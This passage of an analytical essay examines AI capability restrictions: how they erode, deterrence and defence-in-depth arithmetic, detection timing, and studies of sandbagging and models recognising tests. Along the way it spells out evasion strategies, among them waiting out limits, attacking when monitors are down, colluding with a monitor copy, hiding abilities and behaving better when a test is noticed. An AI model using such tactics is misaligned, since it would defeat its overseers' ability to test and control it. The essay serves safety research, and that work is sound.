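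Bostrom did make the stronger claim in an interview for Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us*, where he said that people can't expect to keep a superintelligent genie locked up forever, "or even for a short time". His reason was again that such a system might trick its human gatekeepers. That claim makes it harder to defend him by saying that he merely left the date open. In the same interview, however, he allowed that limits could be useful in the initial stages of developing such a machine. The two statements are consistent if the limits work while the system is still fairly weak and fail soon after it becomes superintelligent.

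With a weaker system, the time a limit buys depends on how much faster the agent erodes it than ordinary users do. In the running example, a half-life of six months bought twelve months. An agent that doubled the rate of erosion would cut the half-life to three months and the time bought to six. To cut the time bought to one week, it would have to erode the limit about 52 times as fast. That is a lot to expect from an agent that collects knowledge and tools over time, but quite possible for one that finds a single trick that defeats the whole restriction. The argument is therefore much stronger against limits that can fail all at once, such as a locked-down machine with an undiscovered bug, than against limits that an agent has to wear down gradually.

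A strategic agent might instead wait for the limit to fail by itself. The restriction then delays the danger for as long as the agent waits. The agent could use that time to prepare, or to hide its abilities by sandbagging, so the overseers do not get the full benefit of the delay. They still get some benefit if they continue safety research.

A system that escapes may also lack the skills to do damage. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* proposed never letting a system see program code, and guessed that a moderately superintelligent one would need several weeks to learn to hack if it got onto the internet anyway. That is a fairly long time for shutting down a server, though a short one for alignment research. However, current coding models could hardly be useful if they were never allowed to see code.

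Even Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, presents the difficulty as partly a lack of time. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, he does not call any of the difficulties he lists impossible to solve, given 100 years and unlimited retries. He expects that people will have neither, and will have to succeed on the first attempt that matters. A restriction could in principle help with both, because developers can learn from the mistakes of a system too limited to cause lasting harm. Whether it helps enough depends on how long it lasts, and Yudkowsky would presumably say that a few months are not much compared with a century.

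### Superintelligence by definition

One stronger version of the argument does not depend on timing. If a superintelligence is by definition vastly better than humans at every cognitive task, then nobody can restrict it to being bad at one of them, such as hacking, because the restricted system would not be a superintelligence. Carlsmith accepts this, and concludes that restricting capabilities can only be part of the solution, because alignment methods eventually have to work on full superintelligences.

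The objection applies only to limits on a system's cognitive abilities, not to limits on its surroundings. A superintelligence could be better than any human at hacking and still run on a machine with no network connection. Carlsmith thinks controls on an AI's surroundings could in principle contain even a superintelligence, though he expects people would need help from trustworthy superhuman AIs to build them.

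The strict definition is also not the only one in use. Bostrom describes a superintelligence as smarter than the best human brains in "practically every field", which allows for some exceptions. And a definition can't prevent anyone from building a system that surpasses humans at everything except attacking computers, even if that system wouldn't meet the strict definition. Building one is difficult in practice because the skills overlap. Someone who understands programs well enough to repair them already knows much of what an attacker needs. Developers would need experiments to find out whether they can separate the two skills in a very capable system.

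Differences in ability also matter above the human level. Carlsmith gives the example of a superintelligence that is far better than people at hacking or persuasion but faces defences run by weaker AIs that are also better than people. The outcome could depend on how good each side is, so a developer who limits the stronger system's hacking skill may still enable the defences to hold.

Carlsmith values capability control mainly for its use on the AIs that come before superintelligence. He thinks the most plausible way to solve the whole alignment problem relies heavily on systems that are narrower, less capable, or not agents. Ideally these would fall into what he calls a "sweet spot", where they can contribute enormously to safety research but cannot overpower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Effective limits on capability would help developers keep them there. He wants developers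 to rely on such limits only until they have a mature science of shaping AIs' motivations, and to reach that point before anyone builds a full superintelligence.

This reply depends on the sweet spot being wide enough for developers to find. If AIs become dangerous at about the level of ability where they start to be useful for alignment research, no limit can make them both safe and useful, which is Bostrom's dilemma about stunting. Uneven abilities could help if a system is excellent at mathematics and poor at deception, which would make it a good research assistant, but they could also hurt if its strengths are reversed.

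### The proof that perfect containment is impossible

A second attempt to avoid the question of dates comes from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and cannot compute. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that strict containment is impossible in principle. A later version appeared in a journal in 2021.

The proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can do this for every program and every input, though many individual cases are easy.

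Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether a procedure could decide if a program will harm people. The procedure, Harm(R, D), takes a program R and its input D, which for a superintelligence would be the state of the world. It must return "true" if running R on D harms humans and "false" if it doesn't. A perfect container would run the program if and only if Harm returned "false".

Now take any program T with any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm, which does two things in order:

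1. It runs T on I, sealed off from the world so that this step can't hurt anybody.
2. If that ever finishes, it carries out an action that harms humans.

HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T finishes, so

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I

Anyone with a working Harm procedure could therefore solve the halting problem by writing HaltHarm for a given program and using Harm to check whether HaltHarm was dangerous. Since nobody can solve the halting problem in general, neither a working Harm procedure nor a perfect container exists. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a related result, Rice's theorem, rules out a general test for whether a program is superintelligent.

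The mathematics is sound, but the words "if and only if" make the conclusion much narrower than the paper's title. They require the perfect container to stop every harmful program and run every harmless one. The proof does not apply to a cautious container that sometimes refuses harmless programs. Such a container could refuse any program with the harmful action in its code. It would wrongly refuse HaltHarm when T runs forever, but it would never let a harmful program through. A container that refused everything would be just as safe, but useless. Real restrictions lie somewhere in between, and the proof does not show how much usefulness a developer would have to give up.

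A guard also doesn't need to predict what a program will do if it can intervene when the program attempts the harmful action. This works only if the guard can recognise the action, so superhuman strategies are still a problem.

The proof also assumes that the machine has at least one harmful action available, and capability restrictions are meant to remove such actions. A machine with no means of causing harm causes none, whatever program it runs, so there is nothing left to decide. It is very hard to be sure in practice that a machine has no such means, because a person who reads its output and acts on it is also a means. This difficulty is Bostrom's point about gatekeepers, and it does not depend on the halting problem.

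The theorem also doesn't rule out verifying particular programs. Engineers use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended, for restricted kinds of software such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this won't help with a superintelligence. They expect people to want it to work on problems like epidemics and poverty, and therefore to write it in an unrestricted programming language and give it powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as input. That prediction is reasonable, but it isn't part of the proof. A company could also verify the much smaller program that decides which files may leave the machine, instead of verifying the AI itself.

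A problem with no general solution can still have many solved cases, even if each one takes a lot of work. Alfonseca and colleagues' own comparison with "busy beavers" supports this. A busy beaver is a simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, but when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians already knew the maximum number of symbols for programs with up to four internal states, and they settled the case of five in 2024.

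The proof also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, but people open apps every day, confident that it won't. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and concede that computability theory can't settle the matter. A general procedure for checking whether an AI's values will lead it to harm people would run into the same theorem, so the proof gives no reason to prefer one of Carlsmith's levers, shaping an AI's goals, to the other, limiting its abilities. A developer who hopes that a restriction will last a year doesn't need the universal guarantee that the proof rules out.

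### False confidence

The last step in the argument is that a limit may make the people who rely on it overconfident. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher reports Bostrom's worry that physical boxing may lull people into "a false sense of security". A box can have weaknesses that its builders never thought of. Danaher gives the example of an AI that might send radio signals by moving electrons inside its own processor, and he suspects that few readers would have thought of this unprompted.

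The example explains how a box could be weaker than its builders believe, but it isn't evidence that the box would make them more reckless, and Danaher cites none. A limit is worse than no limit only if it leads people to take extra risks that outweigh the protection it gives.

A small calculation gives an idea of how large they would have to be. Suppose a restriction removes a fraction *e* of the harm to be expected from each hour of an agent's work, and suppose the company, feeling safer, uses the agent *k* times as much as it otherwise would. The total expected harm, compared with having no restriction, is then

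k × (1 − e)

The restriction does more harm than good if false confidence leads the company to use the agent so much more that total harm rises. If the restriction removes 75 per cent of the harm from each use, the company would have to use the agent more than four times as much for this to happen. After one half-life, the restriction removes only 37.5 per cent, and using the agent more than 1.6 times as much is enough.

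If a company tripled its use on the day of release, harm would start at three quarters of what it would have been without any restriction. If the limit had a half-life of six months, harm would pass that unrestricted level after about one month and reach nearly twice that level after six. These numbers are invented, and harm may not rise in proportion to use. But they show that false confidence is a more serious objection to eroding limits than to permanent ones, because people may keep trusting a limit at its original strength long after it has weakened.

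On the other hand, people who know that a limit erodes have less reason to trust it too much. Some developers are open about the weaknesses of their limits, as Anthropic is with Fable 5. But such statements come from the specialists who design and study the limits, and an engineer who joins the company a year later may hear only that the agent "doesn't know security" and so give it access to a sensitive server. Specialists can also be overconfident if they have tested the restricted model only with a poor scaffold.

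Researchers could test the claim by comparing teams that use a restricted agent with teams that use an unrestricted one. They would record how much access each team grants, how carefully the team reviews the agent's work, and whether the team becomes stricter as the limit ages. If the teams with the restricted agent grant far more access and never take it back, the objection holds for those teams. A company can reduce the danger by giving each permission an expiry date and renewing it only after a new test of what the agent can do.

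## What an imperfect limit adds: higher costs for the agent and another layer of defence

The case against eroding limits depends on whether a strategic agent can find a way around them. But an agent that has found one still has to decide whether to use it. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the example of a person who might be able to rob the local drug store and get away with it. How hard the robbery would be still affects whether they try. A limit can therefore change what an agent does even when the agent could get around it.

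### When misbehaving pays

Whether an AI prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option depends partly on its motives. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money (ambition), how much she minds stealing (inhibition), how much she dreads getting caught (failure aversion) and how content she is with her job (satisfaction).

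Most of this fits into a simple formula. Let S be the value the agent places on succeeding, F the value of failing and C the value of cooperating, and let p be the chance of success as the agent estimates it. An attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F, so the agent misbehaves only if

p > p* = (C − F)/(S − F)

Suppose the software agent from the running example values a successful intrusion at 100, a failed one at 0 and ordinary work at 50. Its threshold p* is then 0.5. With full security knowledge it has a 60 per cent chance of success, so an attempt is worth 60 and it attacks. If a restriction cuts that chance to 40 per cent, an attempt is worth only 40, less than ordinary work, so the agent keeps repairing database queries even though four attempts in ten would still succeed.

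A limit can also deter an agent without lowering its chance of success, if the remaining routes are more burdensome, for example because they take more computing time or require the agent to do something it dislikes. If these burdens lower the agent's payoff by *k*, the threshold becomes (C + k − F)/(S − F), and a *k* of 20 raises it from 0.5 to 0.7. The same reasoning applies to people who want to misuse a system. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that removing knowledge may not stop an adversary with unlimited resources, but they consider it worthwhile to make misuse harder for the great majority whose resources are limited.

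Because p is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success, a limit deters only an agent that knows about it. An agent that overrates its chances will attack anyway, and will fail more often than it expects.

Erosion gradually undoes the deterrent. If the restriction's effect on p starts at 0.2 and has a half-life *h*, the agent's chance after *t* months is

p(t) = 0.6 − 0.2 × 2^(−t/h)

This chance reaches the threshold of 0.5 after exactly one half-life. An agent that expects this may wait, unless its overseers renew the limit before then or make cooperation more attractive. If they raised C from 50 to 70, the threshold would be 0.7, and the agent would keep cooperating even after the limit no longer had any effect.

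### Very ambitious agents

If the agent instead values success at 1,000 and everything else as before, the threshold falls to 0.05, so a limit would have to push its chance of success below 5% to deter it. An attempt is worth 600 to the agent without the restriction and 400 with it, compared with 50 for cooperating, so the restriction does not change its choice. The threshold approaches zero as S rises, and a half-effective limit does not deter an agent that values success vastly more than anything its overseers can offer. The limit still stops a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

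According to Carlsmith, traditional arguments about AI takeover picture a superintelligence that could take over very easily and by many different routes. Such an agent hardly needs to consider failure and can choose a route it has no objection to, so its decision depends only on whether it prefers success to cooperation. Once restrictions remove the easy routes, it also has to weigh the risk of failure and any objections it has to the routes that remain. For example, without network access the software agent has to get its attack past an engineer, which is less attractive if its training has made it reluctant to deceive people.

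An agent's attitude to risk matters as much as its goals. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs so that each additional dollar means less to them, and then paying them to cooperate. In their main example, an AI with wealth of *w* dollars has the utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Control of the universe is worth 1 to this AI, and a few hundred dollars is worth nearly as much. Suppose it gives a rebellion a 50 per cent chance of success and thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promised. It cooperates if

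0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which takes a payment *x* of about $394. An AI that simply maximised expected resources would demand more than half the universe.

A leaky limit can make a bargain with such an AI possible, because the AI will cooperate only if rebellion has a real chance of failing. If it put its chance of successful rebellion at 60 per cent, no sum would buy its cooperation, because a promise it trusts at 51 per cent is never worth more than 0.51 to it. If a restriction cut that chance to 40 per cent, about $154 would be enough.

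Nobody knows whether future AIs will be this cautious, and the trend among current models is not encouraging. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure payment that a model valued as much as the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they classify as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more risk-averse. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that these choices may not predict how a model acts as an agent. They also tested only even odds, whereas a takeover attempt might offer a small chance of an enormous gain.

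Developers may be able to train models to be cautious. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character and trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to act as if that description were always in their instructions. Google's two Gemma models became about as cautious as they were when given the description directly, but Alibaba's two Qwen models changed much less. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, rejecting good bets close to the intended threshold. The bets were hypothetical, so the experiment shows that training can change a model's stated threshold, but not that the new threshold would hold if the model had a real opportunity to escape.

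Deterrence can also remove the warning that a failed attack would give. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that published Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, objects that the proposal would eliminate such "warning shots", because AIs would rebel only once nobody could stop them. The reply there is that an AI paid to reveal its own misalignment gives a similar warning without the damage. The objection is stronger against a capability restriction alone, which offers no such payment. If the software agent waits until its chance of success exceeds 50 per cent, its first attack will probably succeed. The more ambitious version might attack at 6 per cent and almost certainly give itself away, though it also has reason to wait if it expects only one try.

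### Layers that fail together

If an agent is not deterred, other safeguards may still stop it. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for combining several protections that are each meant to be sufficient alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the layers add nothing.

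Real safeguards lie between these extremes, but even a modest shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Three independent layers that each fail 20 per cent of the time all fail 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of the time. Now suppose a single cause defeats all three in 10 per cent of cases, while each layer still fails 20 per cent of the time overall. In the remaining cases each layer must then fail with a probability of 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent, so the chance of joint failure is

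0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.101

That is more than twelve times the independent figure, even though each layer is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the combined failure rate at about 10 per cent, while adding one that also failed 20 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 2 per cent. A developer should therefore often prefer a mediocre safeguard of a new kind to a good one of a kind already in use. Dung and Mai recommend the same priority for research.

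This arithmetic assumes that an attack has to get through every layer, but often each safeguard covers a different route. If network isolation fails 5 per cent of the time, code review 20 per cent and the engineers' resistance to persuasion 30 per cent, an agent that can choose any of these routes will try persuasion and succeed 30 per cent of the time.

An agent can also choose when to attack. Suppose it does have to pass all three layers, and each is out of order on a random 20 per cent of days. All three are then down together on about three days a year, so an attack on a randomly chosen day has a 0.8 per cent chance of coming when they are all down. But an agent that can tell when they are down, and is willing to wait, has a 95 per cent chance of getting such a day within a year. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the agent from learning which of its monitors are working.

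Layers can also strengthen one another. Carlsmith notes that overseers often lack the resources to check everything an AI does, and that checking a sample works badly if the AI needs only a few actions to succeed. Suppose reviewers look at a random tenth of the software agent's actions and recognise any harmful one they see. An attack that takes three harmful actions escapes them 73 per cent of the time, but one that takes twenty escapes only 12 per cent of the time. An agent that never learned about security will probably need more steps and more attempts, so filtering its training data also makes the reviewers more effective.

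### Which restrictions share a cause

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AIs safe against seven conditions under which they might fail. The cheapest techniques, which train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI or supervision from a weaker overseer, share almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same standard training process. For example, a model that was already deceptive could fake good behaviour under any of them. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model applied what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai based these judgments on argument rather than experiments, and they studied methods of shaping behaviour rather than limits on ability, but looking for shared causes of failure also works for restrictions.

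Limits that developers add by training a finished model are likely to fail together, because a short run of further training can undo many of them. Limits in the surrounding system, such as access rules and monitors, work only while the model stays on the developer's machines. Filtering the training data relies neither on training added later nor on where the model runs, so Siddiqui and colleagues consider it the strongest defence for open-weight models. They consider controls in the surrounding system the best protection against a model that works out the missing knowledge for itself.

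A monitor may also share the faults of the AI it watches. Carlsmith points out that copies of the same model are highly correlated in how well their goals match what people want, and that some correlation probably remains between generations and between companies that train in similar ways. If the monitor is a copy of the AI it watches, the two might also cooperate against the overseers. As a precaution, overseers can feed the monitor fake examples of bad behaviour and see whether it reports them.

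The pairings below are inferences from how each restriction works, not measured rates of joint failure.

| Restrictions | What could defeat both | How independent they seem |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and unlearning | A short run of fine-tuning | Hardly at all |
| Network ban and output monitor | Theft of the weights | Independent against ordinary mistakes, but not against theft |
| Refusal training and a monitor built on the same model | A fault in their common training, or collusion | Hardly at all |
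| Filtered training data and network ban | An internet connection, which supplies both security manuals and a way out | Fairly, until somebody makes the connection |
| Filtered training data and a monitor built on a different model | No obvious single technical fault | The most independent pair here |

No attacker is needed to remove two layers of defence. A manager could do it with one seemingly harmless decision, by connecting the software agent to the internet so that it can look up documentation. Commercial pressure can defeat even the most independent pair of layers, if the company drops both the filter and the monitor to save money or keep up with a competitor. Dung and Mai count unwillingness to pay for safety among their seven conditions for this reason.

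### Keeping a system in the sweet spot

Deterrence and layered defences work best on AIs that have a real chance of failing. These include AIs in Carlsmith's "sweet spot", which are useful for safety research but too weak to overpower humanity. They could also help find security holes and monitor other AIs.

AIs do not stop improving when they become useful, so restriction would be needed to keep a system in the range where it can help with safety research but cannot take over. Suppose a system's research skill and its dangerous skills, such as hacking and persuasion, both stand at 60 on some scale. At 60 in research skill it starts to be useful for safety research, and at 80 in the dangerous skills it could take over. If both rise by 5 points a month, developers have four months of useful and reasonably safe help. If they limit the growth of the dangerous skills to 2 points a month without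 slowing the growth of research skill, they have ten months. Stronger defences also extend this period, because they raise the level of dangerous skill needed for a takeover.

A system that can't take over may still be dishonest. Carlsmith warns that an AI asked to strengthen defences might deliberately leave a gap in them, so people would still have to check its work.

The main objection is that the sweet spot is hard to locate because real abilities are uneven. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts continuous improvement along a "jagged frontier" instead of separate stages. In that case, there would be no buffer between the arrival of expert AI scientists and the widespread use of AI agents in high-stakes settings. Developers might learn they had been in the sweet spot only after leaving it.

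Uneven abilities can also work in a developer's favour. *Bounded AI might be viable* describes a "Goldilocks zone" in a space with one dimension for every ability, where danger comes from certain combinations. A developer might then keep a system safe by withholding one ability from each dangerous combination while letting everything else improve. But somebody has to find out which combinations are dangerous, and even ten abilities form 120 groups of three. The work may also require the withheld ability. For example, an AI that helps to build better monitors has to understand how monitors fail, which is also what it would need to know to evade them.

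Developers can look for the upper edge by having a red team (people or AIs who play the attacker) test a system's surroundings. Carlsmith suggests testing a five-step escape one step at a time, so that no successful test lets the system out. If the attacker manages each step half the time and the steps are independent, the whole escape succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, which is low enough to deter even the ambitious agent, whose threshold is 5 per cent. But if all five steps depend on the same underlying skill, an attacker that manages the first will manage the rest, and the true figure is closer to 50 per cent.

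## Why delay counts only if the erosion is noticed

A restriction that still partly works gives its developer a chance to replace it before it fails, but only if someone notices the erosion in time. Security engineers face the same problem with safes, fences and computer networks, and they approach it by comparing three lengths of time.

### Delay, detection and response

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed measuring computer security in time. The central formula of this approach is

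P > D + R

P, the protection time, is how long a defence delays an attacker, D is how long defenders take to notice the attack, and R is how long they take to stop it. Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop whose window breaks at the first hammer blow, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the police need about two minutes, which leaves the shop exposed for 121 seconds. The owner can then work out how much thieves could carry away in that time. Schwartau recommends assuming that P is zero for computer networks too and concentrating on faster detection and reaction, because nobody knows how long the networks' defences will hold.

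People who guard buildings have a similar rule. Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a textbook on physical protection, told Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, that "delay without detection is not effective". An hour that a burglar spends cutting through an unwatched fence does not help the guards. If the police take 20 minutes to arrive, the barriers have to hold for more than 20 minutes. According to *Access Delay*, a chapter of Garcia's textbook, few sites can keep enough guards to cover every valuable object, so barriers have to delay a detected intruder until the guards arrive. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, therefore starts the design of a system with the response time, and then considers how long each barrier holds.

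*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, defines the "critical detection point" as the last place on an intruder's route where an alarm still leaves enough time to respond and prevent a theft.

The rule that delay counts only if the erosion is noticed is slightly too strict for AI. A museum gets no safer while a thief is drilling, but a restriction that erodes unnoticed for a year still postpones the danger for that year, and researchers may use the time to improve other defences. The developer does lose the chance to replace the restriction before it fails. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders know of or expect a capability and when malicious people can use it. A delay that defenders neither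 notice nor expect adds nothing to that buffer.

### Where to set the alarm

To apply the formula, a developer needs an alarm level. This is a level of ability, below the dangerous one, at which the developer treats the limit as failed and starts to replace it.

| Term | In a jewellery shop | For an AI restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Protection time, P | How long the window holds | How long the system takes to get from the alarm level to the danger level |
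| Detection delay, D | Time until the alarm goes off | Time from crossing the alarm level until the developer knows |
| Response time, R | Time until the police arrive | Time to put another safeguard in place |

Suppose a company tests its agent every three months and takes a month to analyse the results. If the agent crosses the alarm level the day after a test, the company won't know for about four months. Building a replacement safeguard takes another three months, so P must exceed seven months.

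If the dangerous ability doubles every *d* months, the alarm level A can be no higher than

A = L × 2^(−(D + R)/d)

where L is the danger level. With a doubling time of four months, the ability grows about 3.4-fold in seven months, so the company has to set the alarm near 30 per cent of the danger level. If the agent becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert ten hours, the company must act when the agent can complete tasks that take three.

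The four-month doubling time is an assumption. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, which it regarded as an upper bound on the doubling time. At that rate, an alarm at 55 per cent would be early enough, but it would give only three and a half months' notice if the doubling time turned out to be four months. An alarm at 30 per cent is safer, but if the ability doubles every eight months, it gives fourteen months' notice. The company would then start replacing the limit seven months earlier than necessary and lose useful work.

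Cutting a month from the interval between tests helps as much as cutting a month from the response time. If the company tested every six weeks, it could raise the alarm level from 30 to 39 per cent. If it instead kept a finished replacement in reserve, it could raise the level to 50 per cent.

The software agent from the running example approaches its danger point less steadily. It reaches that point, solving 65 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, after twelve months. If the company tests it in months three, six and nine, the month-six test, when the agent solves 50 per cent, is the last that can help. In month nine the agent would solve 59 per cent, but the company would finish its analysis in month ten and the replacement in month thirteen, a month too late. An alarm set at 55 per cent would therefore go off too late, even though it is ten points below the danger point. If the danger point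 were 35 per cent, the agent would reach it after two and a half months, before the first test, so the company would need the replacement ready at release.

An alarm well below the danger level also requires tests easier than the dangerous task. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for the dangerous ability and proposes pairing each one with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. In one example, the model has to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive. Cheaper ones are reassuring as long as the model fails them, since a model that can't answer basic questions about a subject is unlikely to be able to guide an amateur through it. Once the model passes, the cheap test no longer shows how far away the danger is. A company could therefore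 run cheap tests often and move to harder ones when the model starts to pass.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that easier abilities will reliably appear before dangerous ones. The dangerous ability may arrive sooner than expected, between two scheduled tests. It may also arrive at the same time as the easier one, if a single improvement produces both. More frequent testing helps when the gap is short, but it can't give advance warning if both abilities arrive together.

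### What makes detection slower

A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model, so its result is a minimum for the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5 per cent of a set of memory flaws in software. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

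Weak elicitation delays the alarm. In the running example, an alarm at 46 per cent gives the company seven months' notice. If its testers use a poor scaffold that hides ten points of the agent's ability, the agent's real ability has to reach 56 per cent before it scores 46 on the test, which takes another three months. The company then has four months left for a process that can take seven.

Testers who try only the newest model with basic tools may underestimate what AI can do by a whole model generation. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well models repaired software in a minimal scaffold (the tools and instructions around a model) and in the best scaffolds built elsewhere. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent, and a new model in the minimal scaffold typically did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap had narrowed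 by 2025, though the Institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy. Its staff also improved their own agent's results on cyber tasks by working intensively for two weeks on its tools, instructions and structure.

How hard testers must work to find a model's abilities depends on the threat. To judge the risk of misuse, they only need to get more out of the model than attackers can, and testers may have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think the risk from an AI agent acting on its own is harder to assess, because the agent might use abilities that no tester has found.

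The gap between tests is also a bigger problem with a strategic agent. If the agent crosses the alarm level on a random day, the next test is on average six weeks away. But an agent that knew the schedule could save up notes and tools and wait until the day after a test to use them, so the next test would always be nearly three months away. Unannounced tests would make this harder.

A company can also make its own test results out of date. If engineers connect the agent to a documentation search a week after a test, the company has no result for the agent it now uses. Retesting after every significant change in tools would catch this, but not erosion from scaffolds that outsiders build.

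### Abilities that a model hides

Sandbagging can make the detection delay much longer than the testing schedule suggests, because the limit seems to hold every time the company checks it. To study this problem, researchers need models they know are underperforming. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that a model has the ability, then see whether people without the password also find it.

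*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a contest, run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a similarly sized team of auditors had to identify the sandbaggers. Two models were hiding abilities, both versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that the red team had trained to imitate a much weaker 8-billion-parameter model. One, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of test. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and its password was a small change in the indentation of the list of tools.

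The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look suspicious. One overused double negatives, one sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model padded with inactive layers to make it seem larger.

The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly. They recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release, and considered each honest model more than 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging. Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, picked out one of the sandbaggers. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, which the auditors did not rely on.

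The auditors then had another 80 hours, in which they could train the models. When they trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, its scores rose sharply, and they identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one honest model. But they ran out of time to try the same method on Oak with a hacking task, and lost confidence in their earlier, correct verdict. They finished with two of the five models right, still worse than chance.

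A developer who relies on a restriction does not need to know whether a low score was deliberate, because the alarm depends on what the model can do. Training on one correct example always restored both sandbaggers' full performance on the task in question, so a company could train a copy of its agent on a few correct examples before each test. The honest models sometimes improved too, which made it hard to tell which models were sandbagging, but for an alarm, overestimating a model's ability is an error on the safe side.

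But the method has to target the right ability. Training a model on tasks where it was not sandbagging did not bring out what it was hiding on others. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model with its own reasons for hiding something. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply correct examples of a kind of attack that hasn't been discovered. The auditing experiment was also too small to establish a general rate at which auditors would miss a sandbagger, since it had one group of auditors and only ten models across a practice game and the final one.

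Taylor and colleagues note that a restriction can even cause the problem, because shallow unlearning may only suppress an ability. The developer would then see low scores and believe the restriction had worked.

There is much less evidence that models sandbag without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. The search would have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention.

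### Models that recognise a test

A model can deliberately underperform in tests while performing well in ordinary use only if it can tell the two apart, and more models now can. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Constantin (2026) names Kimi K2.6 as another such model in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* and attributes the findings to Neo Research.

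Recognising a test need not change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. During long tasks, the models came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to impress the testers. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the description was correct and lowered them if it was wrong.

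A quick experiment on Anthropic's models points to a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. The result may also fit with OpenAI's, because the mention of "agent behaviour" reveals part of the test's purpose as well as its existence.

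Both experiments measured how models behave rather than what they can do, so neither shows a model concealing a skill. But they weaken the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does when deployed. If the difference depends on the model knowing what a test is for, capability tests may be especially vulnerable, since a set of hacking tasks is obviously about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that allow people to monitor frontier models are weakening.

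### Public and hidden erosion

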